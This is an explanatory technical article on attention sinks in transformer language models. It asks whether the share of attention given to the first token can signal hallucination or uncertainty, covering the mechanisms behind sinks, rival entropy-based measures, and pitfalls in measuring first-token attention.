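# Attention to the First Token as a Signal of Hallucination and Uncertainty in Language Models

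## What is the claim about attention to the first token?

First-token attention is the share of a language model's attention that goes to the first token of its input. A token is a unit of text, usually a word or part of one, and attention is the operation a model uses to draw on earlier tokens while it processes a later one. In most current models, the first token receives a lot of attention even though it often carries no content. Some researchers think its share rises when a model lacks support for what it is writing. If so, a high share could be a sign of uncertainty or of a hallucination, which is a fluent statement that is false or that the supplied text does not support.

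### How a head divides its attention

Large language models are transformers, a type of neural network built as a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). To generate each token, the model processes the text so far, assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one and appends it to the text. Each position in the text has a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token there, and each layer revises these vectors. Attention is the step that moves information between positions. Every layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own learned parameters, so different heads can respond to different patterns.

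A head turns the vector at each position into three new ones. The query represents the current position in its role as the one looking for information, the key is what other positions compare their queries with, and the value is what a position contributes when another attends to it. To process position i, the head scores each available position j by multiplying query and key together:

s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

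Here d is the number of entries in a key. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

α(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / [exp(s(i, 1)) + exp(s(i, 2)) + … + exp(s(i, i))]

The head's output at position i is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

The denominator stops at position i because the causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The first token is therefore the only one that every position can attend to. It can attend only to itself, so later text cannot change its vector. If every prompt opens with the same marker, that marker always has the same key and value in a given head, and only the weight that later positions give it varies.

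The softmax also divides positive exponentials by their total, so the weights at each position sum to exactly 1. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Attention Sink in Transformers* that when no earlier token is relevant, a head's weight still has to go somewhere, and it tends to collect on a few uninformative tokens, which researchers call attention sinks.

Suppose an attention head is processing the fourth token of a text, and the first token scores 3 while the other three score 0. The first token then gets a weight of 0.87 and each of the others gets 0.04. If the third token is relevant and scores 6 instead, it gets a weight of 0.95 and the first token's weight drops to 0.05, even though the first token still scores 3. The first token's weight depends on how the other tokens score, so it might carry information about the rest of the text.

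The first token is usually a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) marker, a special symbol that software places in front of the text, but *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) points out that an ordinary token in first position can collect the attention too. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of the attention went to the BOS marker when they gave a typical prompt to Llama 405B, a large open model from Meta. High attention to the first token is therefore normal in such a model, and any warning of hallucination or uncertainty would have to come from a change in that level.

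The same researchers examined one head in Google's open model Gemma 7B that shows how such a change could arise. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the BOS marker, whose value vector is so short that the head adds very little to the model's computation. Copying heads find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and promote whatever followed it. When there is nothing to copy, they too often attend to the BOS marker, according to *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024).

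Attention heads default to the first token when the patterns they respond to are absent. This suggests the hypothesis that a model answering without support has less to match or copy, so more of its heads default to the first token. But whether a pattern's absence is related to uncertainty depends on the pattern. The apostrophe head, for example, defaults to the first token at every position that does not follow an apostrophe, whether the sentence is true or false.

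### Hallucination, uncertainty and the scoring of detectors

Researchers use "hallucination" both for statements that conflict with facts about the world and for statements that depart from a supplied text. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives examples of each. In the first, a model says the capital of Saudi Arabia is Dammam, when it is Riyadh. In the second, a model is given a passage about plastic pollution and marine life, and answers a question about the harms of plastic by writing that it disrupts recycling in cities. A statement can be one kind of hallucination without being the other. In another of the paper's examples, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which may well be true but is not in the reference text. The idea that copying heads go idle best fits departures from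 a supplied text, because the model had a passage it could have drawn a supported answer from. When a question comes without a passage, the prompt may contain nothing to copy, even for a correct answer.

Uncertainty is a different matter from error. A common measure is predictive entropy, the spread of the model's probabilities over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the model puts nearly all its probability on one token, H is close to 0. If it divides the probability evenly among four, H is log 4, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. Entropy can be low when the model is wrong, as when it puts 97% on "Dammam", and high when almost any answer would be right, as when it is asked to name any color. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty that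 comes from a model's lack of knowledge, which it ties closely to hallucination, from uncertainty that remains because several answers are equally valid. Predictive entropy alone does not distinguish the two.

Most of the experiments label answers as correct or incorrect and test whether some internal measurement predicts the label, so they test for error directly and for uncertainty only by implication. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that takes the measurements as input and learns how much weight to give each. They usually score a detector, whether a probe or a raw measurement, by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one. If two hallucinated answers have first-token attention of 0.70 and 0.50, and two correct ones have 0.60 and 0.40, the hallucinated answer has the higher value in three of the four possible pairs (the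 exception is 0.50 against 0.60), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A raw measurement that scores well below 0.5 is also informative, but its lower values are the ones that signal hallucination.

### Why look inside the model?

Many established methods for detecting hallucinations without using attention are slow. One family generates several answers to the same question and checks whether they agree. Semantic entropy, a well-known method of this type, needs 5 to 10 generations per question, according to *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (More and Pawar, 2026). An attention-based detector can use the weights the model already computes while writing a single answer. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) presents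 such a detector, which ran about seven times faster than a sampling method that drew only one extra answer.

The model's output probabilities are also available in a single pass, but they can be high even when the answer is wrong. Alansari and Luqman note that uncertainty-based methods often miss these confident errors, and More and Pawar add that training on human preferences tends to make models overconfident. An internal measurement might avoid both problems, though nothing guarantees it.

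Output probabilities are also a strong competitor. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) computed the entropy at the first meaningful token of the answer, not of the input. On factual questions put to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this entropy matched or slightly beat a method that draws ten additional answers. A detector built on attention therefore has to improve on a baseline that requires almost no extra computation.

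Using this signal also requires access to the attention weights, which exist only inside the network. Outside researchers can read them in models with published weights, but not through a commercial service that returns only text. The company that runs a closed model could still compute them.

### Three versions of the hypothesis

The claim that attention to the first token signals hallucination or uncertainty can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

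- (a) Total first-token attention rises with uncertainty. If you average over all heads, the number goes up when the model is unsure.
- (b) First-token attention rises only in certain heads. The average over all heads may stay flat, because most heads attend to the first token for reasons unrelated to the answer.
- (c) First-token attention helps a trained detector, with no fixed direction. It may rise in some heads and fall in others when the model hallucinates, and a probe learns which is which.

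Version (a) is the strongest claim and the easiest to refute. It requires no training or selection of heads, so if it is true, the plain average alone should give an AUROC above 0.5, whether the outcome is a measure of uncertainty or a label of right or wrong.

The claim about certain heads requires a way to choose them, either from labeled examples or from an independent property such as copying, and the pattern must then appear in those heads on data that wasn't used to choose them. Bazarova and colleagues report that, in the heads their detector selects, hallucinated answers frequently show strong attention to the first token. A signal could plausibly be limited to a few heads. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) found that only a small subset of heads changed their behavior at a hallucinated token, although the change was a drop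 in attention to the immediately preceding token.

Version (c) is the weakest claim. A probe can give one head a positive weight and another a negative weight, so a high AUROC shows that the measurements contain information, but not whether more first-token attention is a bad sign. If the probe also receives measurements of other tokens, a high AUROC may not even show that the first token matters. For example, *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) trains its detector, SinkProbe, on the largest sink scores in each head, whichever tokens they belong to.

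### The rival idea: spread-out attention as doubt

An older and more intuitive idea is that concentrated attention shows confidence and spread-out attention shows doubt. Rikters and Fishel (2017), in *Confidence through Attention*, applied it to machine translation, where attention links each word of the output to words of the source sentence. Their score used the entropy of the attention weights (the formula above, with attention weights in place of probabilities) to penalize translations with scattered attention. The score helped to filter training data but agreed poorly with human judgment, and Rikters and Fishel noted that being confident does not mean being right. Volunteers compared the output of two systems for 200 sentences in each direction between English and Latvian. On a scale from −1 to 1, the agreement between the score and the volunteers was 0.086 in one direction and −0.153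 in the other.

Spread-out attention tends to accompany uncertain predictions, but the strength of the correlation differs between two studies. *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty* (2020) found a strong correlation between attention entropy and predictive entropy in two summarization models. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) compared the two quantities token by token in the responses of reasoning models and found only a weak correlation. The studies used different models and tasks. The earlier one also grouped tokens by predictive entropy and averaged within each group, which can make a weak correlation look strong.

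Newer work applies the idea to hallucination. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that attention entropy in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B separated hallucinated from supported answers with an AUROC of 0.941 on questions that came with a passage containing the evidence. The effect did not hold on datasets without such a passage. More and Pawar found that sudden peaks in attention entropy were associated with wrong answers to mathematics problems, but average attention entropy had the opposite sign in the same classifier. Van Dijk (2026) states the rival idea most explicitly in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, which measures how far each head's attention departs from an even spread and trains a probe on the result. On this account, attention concentrates on informative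 tokens when the model is confident, and on misleading tokens when it is confidently wrong. However, the measure captures only how concentrated the attention is, so a head that sends all its attention to an empty BOS marker also counts as highly concentrated.

The two ideas can conflict. If a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the first token and spreads the rest evenly over 50 others, its attention entropy is about 2.24. If the first token's share rises to 0.8, with the rest still spread evenly, the entropy falls to about 1.28. Under version (a) of the first-token hypothesis, this change means the model has become less sure, but under the rival idea it means the model has become more sure. The same conflict arises for any head that already gives the first token more than half of its attention, because a further rise lowers the entropy as long as the other tokens split the remaining attention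 in the same proportions.

When an answer is unsupported, a head could put more attention on the first token and also spread the remaining attention more thinly over the rest of the text. Both ideas would then be right about different parts of the same distribution. A single entropy figure cannot show both changes. Detecting them takes two measurements per head: the first token's share of attention, and the spread of the remaining attention calculated separately.

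## Why do language models attend so much to the first token?

The first token receives a large share of attention even when there is no reason for the model to be uncertain. Su and colleagues report that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often receives more attention than any other token in 98% of the heads. This baseline share depends on a model's design and training.

### From "no-op" to attention sink

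Researchers described the pattern in 2019, before it had its current name. According to Barbero and colleagues, Clark and colleagues saw it in BERT, an early Google model that reads text in both directions, and called it a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing. Vig and Belinkov saw it in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and called it "null attention". The attention collects on structural markers in BERT, such as the one between two sentences, but usually on the first token in models that read from left to right.

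Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in 2023, while trying to make models process endless text efficiently. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) summarizes their results. A model that kept only recent tokens in memory worked well until the first few tokens dropped out. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, then jumped by orders of magnitude. Keeping the first four tokens in memory fixed the problem. Those tokens carry almost no meaning, but the model's attention depends on their presence.

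### A key that matches almost every query

Gu, Pang and colleagues worked out why the first token scores so highly in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. The product of query and key that sets a score depends on their lengths and on the angle θ between them:

q · k = |q| |k| cos θ

In Llama-3-8B, the first token's key is much shorter than other keys, which by itself would give it low scores. But the angle between that key and the other tokens' queries is small, so the cosine is large enough to more than make up for the key's short length. The first token's value vector is also very short, as in Gemma 7B's apostrophe head. The researchers compare the first token to a key bias, which adds a fixed amount to one position's score whatever the text is about.

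Researchers trained small models with an extra key in each attention head that belonged to no token and had a value vector of zero. They counted a head as having a sink if one position received, on average, more than 0.3 of the attention from later positions. In the ordinary model, 18% of heads had a sink on the first token. In the modified model, none did, but 73% had one on the extra key, and the model predicted text equally well. When the researchers gave the extra key a long value vector, the sink moved back to the first token. Training apparently leads heads to attend to a position that adds little to their output, and that position is normally the first token.

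The sink forms early in training. In a run of 20,000 steps, it appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then grew. It did not appear when the researchers cut the training data enough. Later training as a chatbot barely affects it, and 99% of heads have a sink in both the base and chat versions of Llama-3-8B. The subject of the text also made almost no difference.

In one of their tests, random tokens, which are about as unpredictable as text can be, lowered the share of heads with a sink from 99% to 91% in Llama-3-8B and from 97% to 75% in Mistral-7B. If unpredictability raised first-token attention in heads generally, the share should not have fallen. The test is crude, since a count of heads misses any change that doesn't cross the threshold for a sink, and random tokens differ from an unsupported answer in many other ways.

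### How models build the sink

The vector at each position has hundreds or thousands of entries, and in the first token's vector a few of them are enormous. Mingjie Sun and colleagues described these massive activations in 2024. A different team, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how they lead to sinks in Llama and Qwen models:

1. One or two early blocks write huge values into a few entries of the vector. These are usually feed-forward blocks, the part of a layer that processes each position separately.
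2. The values persist through the middle of the network, because each block adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. Late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign.
3. Before each attention step, the model rescales the vector to a standard length. The huge entries dominate and the others shrink almost to nothing, so the result is nearly the same whichever token came first.
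4. The first token's key is therefore nearly constant across prompts. Heads whose queries lie closer to that key than to other keys become sink heads.

The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention step applies the same transformation to it in every prompt. This pushes its vector in the direction that triggers massive activations in the early blocks. In seven models, over 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, but rarely did so elsewhere. Periods and newlines sometimes become attention sinks too, because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

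Sinks often form through massive activations, but not always. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra rescaling step reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but barely changed the share of heads with a sink (46.0% to 44.7%).

GPT-2 builds its sink in a way that researchers have traced down to individual parameters. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, studied the 124-million-parameter version, which adds a learned vector to each token to mark its position. The first feed-forward block turns the marker for position 1 into a vector with three huge entries. The key projection, which converts vectors into keys, is sensitive to those entries, and the resulting key lines up with the query bias, a fixed vector b that each head adds to all its queries. If x(j) is the vector at position j and W the key projection, every score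 for position j includes the term

b · (x(j) W)

This term is the same for every attending position. It is especially large for the first token, so that token gets a similar boost from every position in the text.

The researchers confirmed the circuit by disabling parts of it on 300 short texts. In the intact model, first-token attention averaged 0.563 across most layers. It fell to 0.251 without the query bias, and to 0.017 when the first position received the second position's marker. Erasing the first token's content left it at 0.561, so in this model the sink comes from the token's position rather than its content. Other architectures form sinks without a query bias, without feed-forward blocks, or without position markers, so the circuit doesn't generalize.

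A fixed boost stays the same whether or not the model is uncertain. If GPT-2's attention to the first token does vary with uncertainty, the variation must come from the part of the query that changes with the text, or from the scores of the competing tokens.

### What the sink does for the model

One explanation is that the first token gives an attention head somewhere to attend by default. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves this for a simple task. At a designated trigger token, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) marker, and at every other position it must output zero. Any one-layer softmax model that does this almost perfectly must, with high probability, put nearly all its attention on the BOS marker at every non-trigger position.

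If the weights went to ordinary tokens instead, those tokens' value vectors would have to be close to zero to keep the output at zero, and the model could not then recover their average when the trigger appeared. ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to 1, solves the same task without a sink. The theorem is weaker for models with several layers, where it guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some non-trigger position.

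Barbero and colleagues propose that attention to the first token helps the whole network by limiting how much information mixes between positions. Each attention layer mixes some, and too much mixing makes the vectors so similar that the model loses distinctions it needs. They derive a limit on how much a change in one token can affect another token's final vector, based on the product of the attention weights along each path between them. A path of three steps with weights of 0.5 contributes 0.125 to this limit. If the first token absorbs most of the attention and leaves 0.1 for each step, the path contributes 0.001.

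To test this, they changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how the change spread. It spread much further when they removed the BOS marker. This fits the explanation, but removing the marker can also impair a model's predictions. In small models they had trained with the marker always first, removing it raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Some of the extra spread in Gemma may therefore come from the unfamiliar input.

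If sinks limit mixing, they should be stronger in larger models, which have more layers to mix through. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads whose average attention to the BOS marker exceeds 0.8 is 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. Gu and colleagues found a trend with size in only one model family, Pythia. But they used a threshold of 0.3, which nearly every head in Llama-3-8B already passes, so their count had little room to grow.

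The evidence on training length is mixed. Barbero and colleagues trained models with 120 million parameters and found almost no sinks when the training texts were 128 tokens long, and many more when they were longer. Sun and colleagues saw almost no trend in 7-billion-parameter models as the maximum length rose from 256 to 4,096 tokens. But the share of heads with a sink fell to 13% when they stopped training the model to predict roughly the first 1,000 positions of each text, and to 1% when they skipped about 2,000. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction, by letting a head ignore distant text. The two teams disagree about the purpose of sinks, but in both sets of experiments the strength of the sinks depends on the lengths used in training.

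### Is the sink inert?

*Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) shows that attention to the first token has an effect in Llama-3.1-8B, despite the name "no-op". The other tokens' value vectors point slightly toward one another, with an average cosine of about 0.2, while the first token's value vector points slightly away from them, at about −0.2. When a head spreads small weights over many irrelevant tokens, their values add up in a shared direction, and the first token cancels part of the sum. Shrinking the first token's value vector toward zero made the model's predictions steadily worse.

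This also complicates the idea that more first-token attention always means a less active head. Cunningham and Cirone approximate the length of a head's output as

|o| ≈ √(α²v² + 2α(1 − α)γ + (1 − α)²κ²)

Here α is the first token's share of attention, v is the length of its value vector, κ is the typical length of the other tokens' value vectors, and γ is the average dot product of the first token's value vector with the others. If κ is 1, v is 0.3 and γ is −0.06, the output is shortest, at 0.27, when α is about 0.88. Raising α further makes the output slightly longer, reaching 0.30 when the first token gets all the attention.

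*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that handle several kinds of input, such as text and sound. Removing the dominant entries from the sinks' keys lowered two models' scores on two benchmarks. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes both readings of the sink, as a no-op and as a carrier of global information that shapes the output.

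In a left-to-right model, a BOS marker carries the same information for every prompt, so the sink can affect the output without containing any information about whether an answer is supported.

### Designs with weak sinks or none

If sinks form because attention weights must sum to 1, relaxing that rule should remove them. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid function, which gives each token a weight that doesn't depend on the others. In a model with a billion parameters, the sink almost vanished, and the prediction loss rose only from 3.07 to 3.10.

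Another option is to keep the softmax and add a gate, which multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token. The head can then contribute nothing, regardless of which tokens it attends to. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* that such a gate cut average first-token attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and slightly improved the model. Sun and colleagues also found that gates remove sinks if they respond to the current text, but that fixed gates leave most of the sink in place.

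| Change | Measure | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid in place of softmax | Heads with a sink | 45.1% | 2.5% | Gu and colleagues |
| Gate on head outputs | Average first-token attention | 46.7% | 4.8% | Qiu and colleagues |
| Gate on head outputs | Heads with a sink | 46.0% | 4.5% | Sun and colleagues |
| Gate on head outputs, tiny model | Average first-token attention | 31.6% | 26.1% | Rizwan and colleagues |

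The tiny model, with about a million parameters, is the exception. Rizwan and colleagues trained it for only 1,500 steps, and its gates stayed mostly open. They call the comparison inconclusive because three runs of the ungated version, identical except for their random starting points, gave first-token attention of 46%, 9% and 41%.

Some recent models have less first-token attention to measure. According to Rizwan and colleagues, 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of weighing each earlier token. The other 24 layers have gates. In a gated model, any information about uncertainty that idle heads carry might show up in the gates instead of the attention weights. Diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several passes, have sinks, but *One Token Is Enough* (2026) notes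 that these often move from one pass to the next.

### Why raw levels are not comparable

A warning threshold tuned on one model could flag every answer from another, or none, because normal levels of first-token attention differ so much between models. An average of 0.5 would be low for Llama 405B, where the BOS marker gets almost 0.8, but about ten times the normal level in Qiu and colleagues' gated model. Even models with the same design can differ. When Sun and colleagues varied only the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, the share of heads with a sink ranged from 19% to 52%. Doubling the amount of training text raised it from 46% to 63%.

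Attention to the first token can also vary within one model for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. Ran-Milo describes a head in Llama 2 7B, documented by Guo and colleagues in 2024, that attends to many different tokens when the input is code but almost entirely to the first token when it is a Wikipedia article. A detector that relied on this head might rate the model as less certain on prose than on code, even if the model were equally accurate on both.

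Heads that already give the first token most of their attention can give it only a little more. If the first token's score goes up by 1 and the other scores stay the same, a head that gave it 0.50 of its attention now gives it 0.73, but a head that gave it 0.95 only goes to 0.98. A plain average over heads could therefore miss a signal in the heads where the sink is strongest.

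## How is attention to the first token measured?

Each attention head produces a triangular table of weights, with a row for each position that attends and a column for each position it can attend to. First-token attention is the first column of this table. In layer l and head h, the entry A(t, 1) is the softmax weight that position t gives to the first token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so a 20-token answer has 20,480 of these weights. A detector has to reduce them to a smaller set of values, and its result depends on how it does so.

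### From many weights to one number

A model generates the token at position t + 1 from the vector at position t, so the attention weights that help produce that token are in row t, as Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*. If a prompt has P tokens and the answer has R, the weights for the answer are in rows P to P + R − 1. Using rows P + 1 to P + R is an easy mistake. It omits row P, which the model uses to generate the first answer token, and includes row P + R, which the model uses only after the answer is complete.

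In a single head, first-token attention at generation step k is A(P + k − 1, 1), and its mean over the answer is

F = [A(P, 1) + A(P + 1, 1) + … + A(P + R − 1, 1)] / R

Version (a) of the hypothesis is about the average of F over all heads. The maximum over heads is less useful in a model with strong sinks. Some heads in such a model put nearly all their attention on the first token at every step, so the maximum stays close to 1 whatever the answer.

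A detector's performance also depends on how it combines values from different generation steps. Van Dijk found that taking the maximum over answer tokens instead of the mean lowered the AUROC from 0.858 to 0.795 on trivia questions answered by Llama-3.2-3B. That detector does not measure first-token attention, so the size of the drop may be different for detectors that do.

Gu and colleagues measure the share of heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds 0.3. They note that no principle determines the best threshold, and they chose 0.3 because it was fairly strict and not too sensitive to text length. This measure shows whether a model has attention sinks, but it is too crude for detecting uncertainty.

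### The sink score, worked through

The average that Gu and colleagues compare with the threshold is the sink score. For the token at position j in a text of T tokens, they define it as

S(j) = [A(j, j) + A(j + 1, j) + … + A(T, j)] / (T − j + 1)

This is the average of a column of the table, including the token's attention to itself. Suppose a head produces these weights for a text of four tokens:

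| Attending position | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | | |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Each row sums to 1. The first column sums to 3.1, so the first token's sink score is 3.1 / 4 = 0.775. The 1 at the top of that column is the same in every text, so it carries no information. Without it, the average is 2.1 / 3 = 0.70. The difference is large here because the text is short. In a text of 500 tokens, the 1 raises an average of 0.70 by 0.0006.

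Published versions of the formula differ in small ways that change the result:

| Calculation | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average with the token's own row | 0.775 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 0.10 |
| Average without it | 0.70 | 0.075 | 0.05 | none |
| Column sum divided by T − j | 1.03 | 0.225 | 0.35 | undefined |
| Average with own row, minus the token's attention to itself | −0.225 | −0.15 | −0.125 | 0 |

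Binkowski and colleagues print the version with T − j for SinkProbe, with positions numbered from 1. It gives the first token a score of 1.03, although an average of attention weights cannot exceed 1, and it divides by zero at the last token. The formula is probably meant for positions numbered from 0, as in most programming languages. The divisor for the first token is then T, and the formula gives the ordinary average.

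Two other formulas support this reading. The SinkProbe paper attributes its definition to Gu and colleagues, whose divisor is T − j + 1. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, an earlier paper from the SinkProbe group (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025), divides each column by its number of nonzero weights, which gives the same divisor. Readers can check the divisor in SinkProbe's code, which the group has published.

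The wrong divisor would barely affect the first token in a long text, but it would double the score of the second-to-last token. SinkProbe keeps the highest scores in each head, so the error could change which tokens it uses. Even with the right divisor, scores near the end of a text are unreliable because they average very few weights. In the example, token 3 scores higher than token 2 mainly because it attends to itself.

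The last line of the table shows the measure from the 2025 paper. Subtracting each token's attention to itself lowers the first token's score by 1, so that score is never above zero. In the example it is the lowest of the four, and a detector that keeps only the largest values could drop the first token.

### Prompt, answer and length

A sink score covers the whole text, and most of that text may be the prompt. Suppose a prompt has 400 tokens, the answer has 10, and hallucinating raises attention to the first token by 0.2 throughout the answer. The mean over the answer rises by 0.2, but the first token's sink score rises by only about 0.005. The causal mask also makes the prompt's attention rows the same whatever the model writes next, so they can reflect the difficulty of a question but cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same prompt.

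Van Dijk's measure of uneven attention gave an AUROC of 0.767 when averaged over the prompt, 0.871 over the answer and 0.822 over both. The results of two studies could therefore differ simply because they averaged over different parts of the text.

Longer texts also tend to lower the first token's share, since attention is split among more tokens. If the first token scores 3 and the others all score 0, it gets 0.50 of the attention with 20 other tokens and 0.09 with 200. Real scores vary more than this, but Gu and colleagues found that they tend to count fewer sink heads in longer texts, so they compare models at a fixed length, such as 64 tokens.

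Length can also create a false signal if wrong answers tend to be longer or shorter than right ones. Li and colleagues found that wrong answers to reasoning problems were noticeably longer, which helped raise the AUROC of uncertainty measures that add up over the response on two mathematics benchmarks. Longer wrong answers could hide a real rise in first-token attention or make it appear to fall. Van Dijk tested prompt length and answer length as predictors on trivia questions, and both did little better than chance or had a weak correlation in the opposite direction. A study of first-token attention needs a similar check on its own data.

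### Which token comes first?

Some tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, add no BOS marker. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models use such tokenizers. The first token of a plain prompt is then an ordinary word or part of one. With a chat template, which wraps a conversation in special markers, the first token is the marker that opens the first turn. Code that looks for a BOS marker would find none in either case, so it should read position 1 and record which token is there.

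An ordinary first word can still become an attention sink, but because the word differs between prompts, it may cause some of the variation in first-token attention. Using the same template for every question avoids this. It isn't a good idea to add a BOS marker to a model trained without one, or to remove it from a model always trained with one, because the unfamiliar input could change the model's behavior.

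A template can also duplicate the BOS marker if it already includes one and the tokenizer adds another. Gu and colleagues prove that, in models without learned position vectors, a run of identical tokens at the start of a text produces identical internal vectors. Each token then has the massive activations that normally mark the first one, and the sink spreads over all of them. When they filled a whole text with one repeated token, the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 99% to zero in Llama-3-8B. If a second BOS marker received the same score as the first, a first-token weight of 0.80 would fall to about 0.44, although the model would be no less certain.

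Padding causes a similar error. Software that processes several prompts at once often adds filler tokens in front of the shorter ones, so the first column of the table corresponds to a filler token, which the model ignores. Processing one prompt at a time, as Binkowski and colleagues did for SinkProbe, avoids this.

Many applications put the same system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before every question. This keeps the first token constant but adds hundreds of attention rows that are identical in every example. Including these rows in the mean makes the differences between sink scores smaller. A mean over only the answer's rows avoids this.

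### Other sinks and hidden tokens

When a head attends less to the first token, the attention may move to another sink rather than to useful text. In Llama-3.2-3B, Binkowski and colleagues found that the token with the highest sink score in a head was almost always in the prompt and was usually the BOS marker. The second-ranked sink was also mostly in the prompt, but lower-ranked sinks were increasingly likely to be in the answer. In the three models whose top sinks they examined, most were special tokens, spaces, punctuation and simple answer-format markers. If a head's first-token weight falls from 0.8 to 0.5 while a newline's rises from 0 to 0.3, the head attends to content no more than before. Measuring total attention to all sinks as well as attention to the first token would reveal such a shift.

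Some models have layers with a sliding window, which lets each position attend only to the most recent tokens. Half the layers in Google's Gemma 2 have a window of 4,096 tokens. In longer texts, positions past the window have exactly zero attention to the first token in those layers, which lowers an average over all layers for a reason unrelated to the answer. Leaving these layers out of the average from the start, or keeping texts short enough to fit the window, avoids this.

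OpenAI's open gpt-oss models use attention windows of 128 tokens in half their layers. They also have a built-in replacement for the sink, as MIT HAN Lab, the group behind the 2023 work on attention sinks, points out. Each head has a learned score that is included in the softmax but doesn't correspond to any token. According to SandAI's *FFA with Attention Sink*, this relaxes the rule that the attention weights must sum to 1. If the learned sink gets 0.6 of a head's attention, the first token 0.1 and the other tokens 0.3, the first token has 10% of all the attention but 25% of the attention to actual tokens. Researchers have to choose which figure to use, and should also record the learned sink's share, because idle heads may use that sink instead of the first token.

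### When the software does not return the weights

Fast attention routines compute each head's output without storing the full table of attention weights. To measure attention, researchers usually switch to a slower routine that returns this table. For a text of 4,000 tokens, the tables for Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads have about 16 billion entries, which take about 33 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each. Binkowski and colleagues note that using SinkProbe efficiently would require specialized code that avoids storing these tables.

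First-token attention needs only one column, which has about 4 million entries across all heads. It follows from two numbers per row:

A(t, 1) = exp(s(t, 1) − L(t)), where L(t) = log[exp(s(t, 1)) + … + exp(s(t, t))]

FlashAttention, a widely used fast attention routine, already computes L(t) internally, and computing the score s(t, 1) requires only multiplying the current query by the first token's key. A company could therefore monitor first-token attention with little extra computation, but measuring the spread of the remaining attention, or finding other sinks, requires more of the table.

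### Why UQAC sets BOS attention to zero

Li and colleagues wanted to remove the attention sink, not measure it. Their method, UQAC, estimates a model's confidence in an answer reached through a long chain of reasoning. It starts from the answer, uses attention to find the earlier tokens that contributed most, and repeats the search from those tokens until it reaches the prompt. It then uses the probabilities of the tokens it found to estimate confidence.

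A strong sink would distort this search because the BOS marker would often look like the most important token, although it carries no content. It would also distort the choice of heads. UQAC uses the 16 heads with the lowest attention entropy, on the assumption that concentrated attention is informative, but a head that sends nearly all its attention to the BOS marker also has very low entropy. Li and colleagues therefore set the BOS weight to zero and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1 before they choose the heads. They also reduce the weights of the ten most recent tokens, which tend to receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning.

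Without that second adjustment, the last row of the worked example changes from (0.8, 0.05, 0.05, 0.1) to (0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5). A row of (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4) gives the same result, although its first-token attention is a quarter as large. Because UQAC discards first-token attention, its accuracy is not evidence for or against the first-token hypothesis. The formula removes the weight at position 1 whatever token is there. Li and colleagues tested nine models, and in the three Qwen2.5 models that token is not a BOS marker.

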